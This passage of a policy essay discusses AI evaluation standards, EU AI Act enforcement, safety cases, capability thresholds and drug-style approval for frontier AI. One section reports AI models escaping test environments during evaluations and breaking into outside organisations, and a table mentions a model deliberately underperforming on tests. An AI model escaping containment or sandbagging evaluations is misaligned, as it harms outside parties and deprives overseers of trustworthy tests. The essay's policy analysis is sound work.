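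Outsiders can also find it difficult to see how a committee reaches its decisions. In November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of EU standards for AI more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

Brundage and colleagues worry that audits could become a "checkbox exercise". Management standards are especially vulnerable to this because a company can produce complete records more easily than a good evaluation.

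These dangers are smaller for a standard on reporting. It could require developers to state, for any benchmark they use, the exact version of the model, which questions they left out, how many attempts the model had, what tools it could use and whether its safeguards were on. This would make differences like those between the two published virology results obvious, and the requirement would still apply after a benchmark went out of date. Committees could begin standardizing complete test methods with narrow uses where people agree on the right answer. EN 71 can specify a cylinder because the size of children's throats doesn't change from one generation to the next, but nobody yet has an equally stable measure of whether a chatbot is dangerous.

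### AI agents that left their test environments

In the summer of 2026, AI evaluations themselves caused harm. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broken into part of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

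On 2 August the Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate a model, restrict its sale in the EU, and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with €10 billion in turnover could face a fine of up to €300 million.

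OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office some documents, but the office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said its requests to developers covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use models. One question was whether developers run their models in environments the models can't break out of.

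Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. In *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Stanciuc (2026) quotes a more cautious spokesperson, who said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was studying the replies.

### Does the Act apply to testing before release?

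The Commission may lack the authority to punish either company for these incidents. Most of the Act's duties for general-purpose models depend on a developer *placing a model on the market*, which means supplying it in the EU for the first time as part of its business. The Act exempts research, testing and development before that point. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the case as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape, and some lawyers think the exemption means it does not.

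The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to collect data. An accidental escape doesn't fit this definition well, even if it leads to an attack on a real company, because the developer had meant to keep the test inside the laboratory.

Supporters of a broader reading can cite the Commission's own guidance. According to Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025), the Commission considers that a model's life begins with its main training run and that the developer's duties continue through all later development and use. People familiar with the inquiry told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research. On this view, a developer must consider what its model might do before releasing it. But the developer may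 not have any duties for a model it never releases.

This matters most in OpenAI's case. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, quotes the company's technical report as saying that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role, and argues that such models may still fall under the Act. The law firm Weil says the Act generally does not cover purely internal models, but can apply if the model is essential to a product or service the company provides, or if its use affects people's rights. A model that helps engineers build a commercial chatbot might meet the first condition, while one that exists only for an experiment probably would not.

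*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal memorandum from Apollo Research, sets out four arguments for applying the Act to models that a developer uses only internally, then tests them against the Act's research exemptions. Pistillo suggests that the provisions can work together. For example, the Commission might exempt a model while researchers are testing it, but not once employees rely on it for ordinary work. Many developers do both at the same time, so the boundary would be hard to draw.

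The duty to report incidents is uncertain for similar reasons. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the Act required OpenAI to report its incident but may not require developers to report future ones.

By signing the code of practice, OpenAI and Anthropic also promised to manage serious risks throughout a model's life, including during its development. The Commission could use a broken promise as evidence that a company had not met its legal duties, but it can impose a fine only if the Act applies. If the exemption covers these tests, a developer could run its most dangerous experiments without any duty under the Act to contain them. Other laws, such as data protection law, could still apply if an experiment harmed outsiders.

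## How are test results turned into a decision about risk?

A test score alone isn't enough to decide whether a risk is acceptable. The decision also depends on how serious the consequences of each kind of mistake are and how often the cases the system gets wrong will occur. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025) works through an example in which engineers can estimate both.

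A neural network trained to find faults in X-ray images of welds classified 231 of 246 test images correctly (94%), but it passed two of the 64 cracked welds as sound. In this example, a human inspection costs £350, and a crack that nobody repairs costs about £49,000 on average. A builder could send an inspector only the images in which the network detects a serious fault. Compared with inspecting every weld, and with an allowance for the small number of test images, this would save about £306 on each sound weld and lose about £2,093 on each cracked one. If cracks are the only faults, the builder saves money overall only when more than 87.2% of the welds are sound. Two builders could therefore be right to make opposite decisions from the same 94% score if their shares of sound welds differ.

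The developer of a frontier model can't do this calculation for a biological weapon. Anthropic knew that Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on virology questions, but nobody knows how many people would try to misuse the model, how much a higher score improves their chances, or what price to put on an epidemic. The developer must instead argue from its test results to a conclusion about risk. Several older industries have a standard form for such an argument, called a *safety case*.

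### Acceptable risk in British law

British safety law requires operators to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. An operator must keep reducing a risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

Suppose an accident at a chemical plant would kill ten people and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year. A new valve would halve that chance for 20 years, preventing 0.01 deaths on average (10 × 0.00005 × 20). If we value preventing a death at £2 million, the valve is worth £20,000. The operator must fit the valve if it costs £15,000, and probably even if it costs £30,000, because that is not grossly more than the benefit. The operator would not have to fit it if it cost £2 million.

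Some risks are too high whatever it costs to reduce them. In 2001, the Health and Safety Executive, the main British safety regulator, published guideline limits in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. A yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 is normally unacceptable for workers, and one above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable for members of the public when someone else imposes the risk on them. Regulators usually require no further action when the risk is below about 1 in a million. Bloomfield and Rushby trace this approach to a public inquiry into nuclear safety. They stress that engineers cannot set such limits alone, because the choice depends on who bears the risk and who benefits.

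The operator has to show that it has met these standards. Nuclear operators in Britain must do so in a written safety case, and the armed forces adopted a similar rule for their aircraft in 2002. Some researchers want AI developers to face the same requirement. Hatz describes a proposal for "affirmative safety", under which developers would have to show that certain risks stay below limits set in advance.

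### The parts of a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. It starts from a *claim*, such as that a civil nuclear reactor cannot explode like a bomb. The *argument* is that a nuclear explosion needs more highly concentrated uranium or plutonium than the core contains. The *evidence* might be measurements of the fuel. The claim also depends on *assumptions*, such as that the fuel in the core is the fuel that was measured.

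Bloomfield and Rushby use the reactor to show that some arguments are much stronger than others. If the core contained enough material for an explosion, the operator would have to argue that the material was very unlikely to come together in a way that caused one. That argument would rest on estimated probabilities, and a mistake in any of them could be fatal.

Real safety cases contain hundreds of smaller claims, which engineers often set out in a branching diagram. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), engineers are supposed to keep the case up to date for as long as the system is in use. Carmakers, hospitals and managers of tall buildings have adopted safety cases too.

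### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably overflowed during refuelling and touched a very hot pipe in a part of the aircraft that had no system for putting out fires.

The Ministry of Defence had a safety case for the Nimrod, finished about 18 months before the aircraft was lost. It had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official inquiry led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that a competent safety case would have found the danger and prevented the accident.

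According to the inquiry's summary, which appears in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the manufacturer, BAE Systems, did the first two phases of the work but left 40% of the hazards it had listed "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". One of them was Hazard H73, a fire started by the hot pipe. The inquiry found that at meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately did not mention how many hazards it had left open. QinetiQ, a defence company acting as the independent adviser, approved the work without reading the reports. The ministry's own team then took over the remaining hazards and classified H73 as "Tolerable". Army Technology reported that the head of that team later told the inquest they had graded an explosion there as "improbable".

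Almost everyone involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. But its permanent equipment for refuelling in the air dated only from about 1989, and the air force had since begun to fly the ageing fleet much harder. In November 2004, four months before the safety case was complete, a hot-air duct burst in another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call".

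People believed they already knew the answer, so they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm it. In a speech to the nuclear industry, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), Haddon-Cave described the same habit in other military safety cases. Consultants who had sometimes never seen the equipment wrote very long documents that gave trivial hazards as much space as catastrophic ones. Auditors checked compliance with the process but not the quality of the argument. The Nimrod's own crews and engineers had no part in writing its safety case, and few knew it existed.

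Haddon-Cave still called safety cases "invaluable". He wanted the armed forces to write short ones themselves, with the people who fly and repair the aircraft, and to rename them "risk cases". Authors tend to collect reassuring facts when they set out to show that a system is safe, but they must start by looking for risks if they have to show how each one is controlled.

### A small safety case for an AI model

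Suppose a developer wants to release a chatbot and claims that it will not materially help somebody with a basic science degree to make and use a known biological weapon. "Materially" needs a number, or no result could contradict the claim. The developer chooses a harmless laboratory task that needs similar skills, and says that the chatbot must raise novices' success rate on that task by less than 5 percentage points. It argues that novices fail mainly because they lack knowledge and practical skill, so a chatbot that hardly helps with the harmless task would hardly help with the weapon.

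| Evidence | What it supports | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The model scores poorly on a virology benchmark | The model lacks knowledge that a novice would need | Testers failed to bring out what the model knows, or it underperformed on purpose |
| Experts spend 200 hours red-teaming the chatbot and get no useful help | The safeguards resist the methods these experts tried | Somebody finds a method that works repeatedly |
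| Novices with the chatbot do about as well as novices with only the internet | The chatbot adds little to what novices can already do | The trial had too few people, or left out a step with which the chatbot would help |

A poor benchmark score is good evidence for the claim, because a model that doesn't know the subject can't teach it. A high score doesn't refute the claim, since the benchmark measures only knowledge, but it leaves the developer with less evidence for it, so the developer must rely more on the trial and the safeguards.

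The trial is the most direct evidence, but it is easy to misread. Suppose eight of 60 novices succeed using the chatbot (13%) and six of 60 succeed using only the internet (10%). The developer could truthfully report no significant difference, but the trial wouldn't establish the claim. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 8 percentage points to a rise of 15, and a rise that large would more than double the novices' success rate. Even if both groups had succeeded exactly 10% of the time, the developer would have needed about 280 people in each to rule out a rise of 5 points.

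Several pieces of evidence can also share a weakness. The benchmark and the trial both rely on harmless questions and tasks that are meant to resemble dangerous ones. If the resemblance is poor, both results lose their value, and a developer that treated them as independent would be too confident.

Some safety cases list such reasons for doubt, which engineers call *defeaters*. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) presents a case for an AI agent, adapted from one by Google DeepMind, with a table of its defeaters. One is that two claims about what the agent cannot do rest on the same kind of substitute test. Another is that nobody has derived the headline target of 1 in 10,000 or assessed how confident to be in it. A third is that employees may behave differently once they are used to the agent, which, according to the paper, better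 evidence cannot settle. Many of the defeaters would make the case fail if it relied only on the agent's inability to cause harm. They matter less because the case also relies on monitoring and other safeguards.

A safety case also makes test results easier to interpret, because an official can see which claim a score supports, what else supports that claim, and which safeguard would have to work if the claim were false.

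### Capability thresholds

Leading AI developers organise these decisions around *capability thresholds*, which are levels of ability that call for stronger protections. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets four, two of which concern chemical and biological weapons. The lower of these, CB-1, covers models that could significantly help people with basic training to make a known weapon. CB-2 covers models that a well-funded team could use to develop a new weapon instead of recruiting a world-leading specialist, of whom there are perhaps a few hundred. The other two thresholds cover AI systems with enough access and ability to sabotage important work, and systems that could automate the work of large research teams.

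For each threshold, the policy sets out a claim for which the developer "should make a strong argument". At CB-1, for example, the claim is that using or stealing the model will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Such a claim is very close to the top claim of a safety case.

But these are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow them if other companies don't. Until February 2026, its policy committed it to reducing the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Anthropic now argues that if a careful developer paused, careless ones could overtake it, leaving the world less safe. That may be true, but it makes the standard depend on other companies' conduct, which a British nuclear operator can't use to justify an avoidable risk.

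Anthropic now publishes a *Risk Report* every three to six months, covering all its public models and some that it uses only internally. Each report presents evidence about what the models can do, describes the protections in place, and assesses the remaining risk and whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether the assessment is good enough. If they rely heavily on the argument that competitors' models are just as dangerous, the board and a trust that helps govern the company must also approve. Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review only when a report both covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research and omits information that readers would need to judge the risk. The trust can ask for a review at other times.

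### When a threshold can't be ruled out

A threshold is most useful when a model is clearly on one side of it. In June 2026, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It called the CB-2 decision "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. Anthropic reached the same conclusion about the next version, Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty". An outside assessment, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, found that the conclusion about Mythos 5.1 depended mostly on evaluations carried out by people, not on automated tests.

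The decision matters because crossing CB-2 would require Anthropic to extend its protections to a wider range of uses. According to its policy log (2026), Anthropic revised the CB-2 threshold on 26 May, shortly before it released Mythos 5, and explained that the new wording tracked the danger better. That may well be right, but outsiders have little reason to trust a close call when the same company writes the threshold, measures the model and makes the decision.

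Anthropic had a similar difficulty with automated research. In February it wrote that confidently ruling out an earlier version of this threshold for Claude Opus 4.6 was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. The model had done so well on most of the relevant tests that the results no longer showed whether it was an able assistant or could replace a researcher. Anthropic's conclusion therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff, as METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* pointed out. Researchers who use a model every day know a lot about its weaknesses, but this was a small group employed by the company that wants to release it.

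The thresholds also give no warning when a safeguard fails. A commentary on the company's latest report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen requests. Anthropic then revised its view of the past risk from known chemical and biological weapons. A safety case would state "the classifiers are running" as an assumption and make someone responsible for checking it.

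According to the same commentary, the policy has no threshold for hacking, even though hacking ability accounts for more of the changes in the report than anything else. A developer that carefully assesses every risk on its list can still miss a risk the list leaves out.

### Looking for reasons to be wrong

Bloomfield and Rushby, who have spent decades assessing critical systems, consider this one of the main ways AI assurance can fail. Aircraft engineers begin with a *hazard analysis*, a systematic search for circumstances in which the system could do harm. AI frameworks tend to begin with a few extreme dangers, and Bloomfield and Rushby could not find out how those dangers were chosen. Small harms can also become intolerable when millions of people use the same system.

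They also consider the usual methods too weak. They argue that random tests and red-teaming justify little confidence, and that training the model further to fix its faults "resembles the fox guarding the henhouse". They prefer separate safeguards around the model, which they found no mention of in the company and government frameworks they examined. The criticism is less fair to Anthropic, which published plans in October 2024 for four layers of protection: access limits, immediate screening, later monitoring, and a rapid response to new ways around the safeguards.

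Bloomfield and Rushby's main worry about safety cases is that people who expect a system to be safe are more likely to notice evidence that agrees with them. Haddon-Cave had the same worry about the Nimrod's safety case. To counter this bias, Bloomfield and Rushby want authors to record every defeater (a reason the safety argument might be wrong) and either refute it or openly accept the remaining risk. They also want somebody to write a *counter-case*, which makes the strongest possible argument that the system is dangerous.

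A test result should count as evidence for a claim only to the extent that it is more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose an official thinks a chatbot's safeguards are equally likely to be adequate or inadequate, and a red team searches for a week and finds nothing. The chance of this result is 95% if the safeguards are adequate, but still 60% if they are inadequate, because a week may be too short to find the weakness. The official's confidence that the safeguards are adequate should then rise only from 50% to 61% (0.95 divided by 0.95 + 0.60). If a longer search would miss a real weakness only 5% of the time, finding nothing would raise the official's confidence from 50% to 95%. Both searches could be reported as "no weaknesses found", so a reader also needs to know how likely each was to find a real weakness.

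Bloomfield and Rushby make a related distinction between what somebody measured and what would be useful to know. For example, testers may have measured that their experts found nothing in a week, when the useful claim is that a novice will not get dangerous help. Engineers can often connect the two with a well-tested theory. A theory of metal fatigue, for instance, lets them infer years of safe flying from months of bending a wing. AI testers don't yet have comparable theories, so they use judgement instead.

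The confidence needed also depends on whether the decision can be undone. A developer that runs a chatbot on its own computers can withdraw it if the developer notices the harm in time. Once the public has downloaded a model, the developer cannot get it back, so it should require much stronger evidence before releasing a model this way.

### Do safety cases create false confidence?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, doubts that such remedies are enough. In a mailing-list discussion of a *New York Times* article, she argued that most of the published safety cases she had seen were incorrect, and that reviewers share the writers' bias. She also argued that regulators would need an impractical amount of expertise to judge a different argument from every company. She preferred detailed rules based on past accidents.

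Habli, Alexander and Hawkins accept that confirmation bias is a credible danger. They reject some other criticisms, such as the claim that engineers write safety cases only once a system is finished. They also acknowledge that researchers have hardly tested whether safety cases make systems safer, so neither side can settle the argument with accident figures.

Detailed rules are currently a poor alternative for frontier AI because there have been few accidents to base them on. A developer will have to make some argument from its test results to its decision, and if it doesn't write that argument down, nobody can check it for mistakes. For example, the target of 1 in 10,000 would look authoritative in a press release, but the table of defeaters shows that it has no derivation.

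The Nimrod case partly supports both sides. The method had recorded the danger that destroyed the aircraft, which BAE Systems' reports listed as Hazard H73 and marked as unresolved. But three organisations were responsible for dealing with it, and the warning did no good because the people who signed the documents had not read them properly.

Leveson's objection is therefore strongest where a reviewer only has to approve the developer's case. A regulator could instead require a named person to accept each unresolved defeater in writing, with reasons, and could pay an outside team to write the counter-case. QinetiQ approved the Nimrod's safety case without reading the reports, but it would almost certainly have had to read them to write a convincing case against the aircraft.

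## Should an AI model need approval before release, as a drug does?

An official who finds a developer's safety case weak may have no power to stop the model's release. The FDA has that power over new drugs in the United States. In October 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that led to modern AI, called for a similar system for AI, as Shibu (2026) reported in *He Helped Create Modern AI*.

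### How a drug gets approved

A company first tests a compound in the laboratory and on animals. Before giving it to people, the company must register it with the FDA as an "investigational new drug" and submit the animal results, including any signs of poisoning. The FDA then decides whether the drug is reasonably safe to test in humans, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *From Lab Bench to Bedside* (2014).

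Human trials have three phases. The figures below come from the FDA and from a study guide, Achievable's *Phases of drug approval*.

| Phase | Participants | Main purpose | Drugs that go on to the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20–100 people, usually healthy | Find a safe dose | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | See whether the drug works, and note side effects | About 30% |
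| 3 | 300–3,000 patients | Confirm the benefit and look for rarer side effects | 25–30% |

Of every 100 drugs that enter human trials, about 70 reach phase 2, 21 reach phase 3, and five or six pass phase 3.

The company next sends the FDA a dossier with all its animal and human data, according to a Florida Department of Health factsheet. FDA staff weigh the benefits against the risks. They can approve the drug, refuse it or ask for more studies, and a company that disagrees can appeal, according to Biotility's *Drug Development Overview*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a drug typically takes seven to eight years to pass through the regulatory process.

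Congress built this system in stages, mostly after disasters. A 1906 law let officials act against mislabelled or dangerous drugs only after the drugs were on sale. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company sold a liquid antibacterial drug, Elixir Sulfanilamide, after checking its flavour, appearance and smell but not whether it was poisonous. It contained diethylene glycol, a chemical used in antifreeze, and killed more than 100 people. A 1938 law made companies submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for licensing AI, notes that the FDA had only 60 days to object. In 1962 Congress extended this to 180 days and required companies to prove that their drugs work.

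### Why the veto matters

In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) argue that required tests and the power to refuse approval strengthen each other. Suppose a company thinks its new product has a 5% chance of causing serious harm. It might accept that risk, because much of the harm would fall on other people. If the regulator accepts only a 1% chance, the company has to run further tests or not sell the product. The regulator can also influence how the company tests, because a badly designed trial may not win approval.

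Even a rich drug maker wants a good reputation with the regulator, because its next drug will also need approval and new drugs usually earn more than old ones. This incentive could be at least as strong in AI, where a leading model may be out of date within a year.

A fine is a weaker incentive than a veto. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, points out that such companies can budget for fines. The institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) also credits the veto with producing knowledge, since people knew little about how drugs worked until companies had to find out to sell them.

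### Does AI meet the conditions for drug-style approval?

In 2024, Carpenter and Ezell set out the conditions that drug approval depends on and doubted that frontier AI met them.

A regulator needs to know what product it is approving. Every pill of a drug contains the same active molecule, but customers can *fine-tune* an AI model (train it further on their own examples), which can weaken its safeguards, or connect it to new tools. Requiring approval for every fine-tuned version could bring the regulator thousands of applications, but without any new approval, somebody could remove an approved model's safeguards and keep using it as if it were still the approved product. A sensible rule would require new approval only for changes that affect dangerous abilities or safeguards, though it often takes a test to identify those changes.

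Most proposals cover models based on the computing power used to train them. Anthropic (2026), in its *Advanced AI Framework*, would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 calculations and that also earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These numbers are fairly easy to check, but computing power is only a proxy for danger. If the computing power needed to train an equally able model fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10^25 calculations today would take about 10^24 in two years and would no longer be covered. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warns that nearly every major AI law relies on a weakening link between training scale and ability. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would regulate companies instead of models. That avoids having to define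 a model, but a regulator that approves releases must still decide which changes count as a new release.

The companies that train leading models are easier to identify, because few can afford to do it. Far more organisations adapt these models and offer them to users. A hospital that adds its own instructions and documents to a model may create a new risk without having the expertise, or the access to the model, to test for it. Medicine has licensed doctors, pharmacists and insurers between the drug company and the patient, but AI has few equivalents. Anyone can download and modify an *open-weight* model, one whose internal numbers the developer has published, so a regulator may know who released it but not who has modified it.

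Risk is harder to measure for an AI model than for a drug. Doctors know what liver damage looks like and can test for it. If 3,000 people take a drug and none suffers liver damage, the true rate is probably below 1 in 1,000, by the rule of three. The worst AI disasters have not happened, so nobody can calculate their frequency from past cases, and people may fail to imagine some of them. Carpenter and Ezell consider this perhaps the greatest obstacle to approval.

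The evidence on hacking has improved since they wrote. Amodei argues that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from his own company, proved the danger was real. Testers can also count how many practice networks a model breaks into, though they can't turn that count into the probability of a national blackout. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes the related criticism that OpenAI's proposal for federal regulation depends on measurement methods, thresholds and assessors that mostly do not yet exist.

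A regulator also has to know which tests a company has run. Drug companies must register a drug before testing it on people, and trials involve hospitals and outside scientists, so a failed trial is hard to hide completely. An AI developer can run a test on its own computers in an afternoon and tell nobody, or run it ten times and report only the best result. *Certified Safe* proposes that the developer and the regulator agree on the experiments while the model is still in training, before either knows the results.

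Development is partly visible, because training a frontier model takes a huge data centre, whose owner can notice. But approval at release could come too late. A failed drug usually does no more harm once its trials end, whereas an unreleased model could be stolen or used by its developer to build the next one. During tests, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems. *Certified Safe* therefore requires two approvals, one before training and one before release. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, is wary of new regulation but thinks it could be practical to make developers evaluate internal models before using them to build successors. He asks who would set the criteria and decide whether a model had met them.

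Finally, the regulator must be able to enforce its decisions. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after release, so the regulator's only chance to stop one may be beforehand. But a U.S. regulator's veto would have little effect on a foreign developer, since Americans could still download its model.

Other countries would therefore need similar rules. Carpenter and Ezell see an encouraging precedent in Europe, which once regulated drugs more loosely than the United States but moved closer to the American standard over time. Many observers now consider Europe stricter.

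Approval would therefore work best for a large domestic developer that keeps its model on its own computers. Even then, the regulator would have to judge the most serious risks without good measurements.

### Beta-blockers and thalidomide

A regulator can err by approving a harmful product or by keeping a useful one from people who need it. Critics of the FDA often cite beta-blockers as an example of the second mistake, because these heart drugs were available in Europe before they were available in the United States.

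The FDA ordered long-term studies because of concern about signs of cancer in animals, according to an Econlib encyclopedia article. In 1981 it approved the beta-blocker timolol for preventing second heart attacks. Estimates of deaths from the delay differ widely. Pandolfi's *The Invisible Graveyard* gives about 30,000, while The Patriot Post (2011) gives up to 100,000. *How many people has the FDA killed today?* (Utopia, You Are Standing in It, 2014) cites an estimate of 119,000 by Louis Lasagna, who studied drug development at Tufts University.

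These totals look like a number of lives per year multiplied by a number of years. Three years at 10,000 lives a year is 30,000, and seven years at 17,000 is exactly 119,000. To judge the totals, we need to check both the lives per year and the number of years.

The figure of 10,000 comes from a 1978 estimate by the researcher William Wardell for a single beta-blocker, practolol, according to a history of the delays reposted on the forum Hubski. Practolol seemed to prevent deaths after heart attacks, but its maker had already withdrawn it from general use in Britain because it damaged some patients' eyes and the lining of their abdomens, which makes it an awkward example of a drug that the FDA should have approved sooner.

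The figure of 17,000 was the FDA's own estimate of how many lives timolol might save each year, and it was an upper limit. Many patients would not have received the drug even if the FDA had approved it earlier. In 2000, nearly two decades after the approval, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco still thought wider use of beta-blockers after heart attacks could save thousands of lives (UCSF, 2000).

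The length of the delay is also disputed. Critics point to clinical evidence from 1974, but Norwegian researchers did not publish their large trial of timolol until 1981. Some caution was reasonable before then, as the deaths from encainide and flecainide later showed.

If only a third of eligible patients would have taken timolol, and the FDA could have approved it three years sooner, then the delay caused about 17,000 deaths rather than 119,000. Nobody knows the right assumptions, but even the lower figure is far more than the number of people Elixir Sulfanilamide killed.

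Supporters of approval can point to thalidomide, which a German company began selling in 1957 as a sleeping pill and a treatment for morning sickness. In *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence*, Javorsky describes how the American application reached Frances Kelsey in 1960, during her first month as an FDA reviewer. Kelsey knew of reports of nerve damage and thought the applicant had not shown that the drug was safe. She refused to approve it, despite dozens of visits from the applicant.

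In 1961 doctors in Europe began reporting severe birth defects. At least 10,000 children were born with them worldwide, many without arms or legs. *Certified Safe* cites 17 cases in the United States. If Kelsey had approved the drug, there could easily have been thousands.

Kelsey refused approval because the company's evidence was inadequate, and this protected people from birth defects she had not predicted. A regulator may therefore do some good before it can list and measure every risk. But it still has to know what adequate evidence would look like, or it could refuse everything.

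### How long is it worth waiting?

Suppose an AI system for diagnosing illness would save 100 lives a month if it worked properly, but there is a 5% chance that it has a hidden fault that would kill 5,000 people before anybody noticed. A two-month test would have an 80% chance of finding the fault if it exists.

On average, the test saves 200 lives (0.05 × 0.80 × 5,000) and the delay leads to 190 deaths (0.95 × 100 × 2), so the test is barely worth doing. If it took three months, the delay would lead to 285 deaths, and the regulator should allow the system's release without the test. If doctors could spot the fault and withdraw the system after 500 deaths, the test would save only 20 lives, and the regulator should allow the release and monitor the system closely.

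For a model that might help somebody start an epidemic, the same calculation depends almost entirely on a guess about how likely its release is to lead to one. If the epidemic would kill 5 million people and the chance is 1 in 10,000, a test that catches 80% of such models saves 400 lives on average. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, it saves 40. With the same benefits and a two-month delay, the test is worthwhile in the first case but not in the second, and nobody knows which estimate is closer to the truth.

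A regulator may worry more about approving a harmful drug than about delaying a useful one, because the public blames it more for the harmful drug. People whom a drug has harmed are easier to identify than people who die waiting for one. Alexander Schmidt, a former head of the FDA, complained that Congress had held so many hearings criticising drug approvals that the agency could not count them, Econlib reports. Congress can also push for faster approval. In 1979 it held hearings on the delays, and the FDA created a faster route for important drugs, according to an article from the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours limited government.

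Reviews can also become slow even when each request for evidence seems reasonable. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Deadly Overcaution* reports that the average review time rose from seven months to 30 within five years of the 1962 law. Most AI models would be replaced before a 30-month review ended. But most of the time it takes to approve a drug is spent waiting to see what happens to patients. Many AI tests take only days, so an AI regulator could set a much shorter deadline.

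### The debate over licensing AI

Supporters of licensing argue that a company that spends three months on safety tests may lose customers to a competitor that skips them. Javorsky, who works at the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks, thinks the FDA solved this problem for drugs by making every company meet the same requirements. But she also considers regulators' growing aversion to risk a major reason that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research fell about eightyfold between 1950 and 2010.

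In an essay, Amodei proposes AI rules modelled on aviation's. Qualified outsiders would test powerful models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a release. Amodei also calls for faster drug approval in the essay, because he expects AI to produce better drugs faster than regulators can process them.

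A drug company must wait for permission to sell a drug, but under Anthropic's detailed plan a developer could generally release a model unless the government acted against it. Under one option, the agency could not act on its own assessment of the risk. It could intervene only in listed circumstances, such as when a developer had not published a required report, or when an outside evaluator lacked time or access or found a significant risk of catastrophe.

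This would make it harder for officials to favour some companies over others. It would also prevent an official like Kelsey from stopping a release just because she found a properly conducted evaluation unconvincing. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to protect its lead.

The AI Now Institute neither endorses nor rejects a new AI agency, but prefers to borrow particular practices from the FDA. It thinks approval fits finished applications better than the general-purpose models behind them, because a regulator can ask whether a hiring tool works but cannot list every use of a chatbot. It also wants developers to prove that their products bring benefits, as drug companies have had to do since 1962, because even a small risk isn't justified if a tool does no good. The institute warns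 against copying the FDA's funding model, in which drug companies pay fees that support the agency's reviews and so gain influence over it.

Opponents expect an AI regulator to repeat the FDA's delays across the whole economy. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, from the newsletter Out of Control, argues that large companies can afford lawyers and withstand long waits, while start-ups and university laboratories can't. A high threshold like Anthropic's would exempt most small developers, at least until they grew. The newsletter also argues that requiring approval could violate the constitutional protection of free speech, because AI models produce text and images. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues instead that a general licensing system would be constitutional.

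Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, fears that officials would use a veto to punish companies the government dislikes. But he thinks formal approval might be better than the informal vetting that followed a June 2026 executive order, because a law could require published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal. The Trump administration has ruled out an "FDA for AI". Its departing AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, argued that heavy regulation would slow innovation and weaken America's lead over China, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects 'FDA for AI'* (2026).

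### Staged and limited approval

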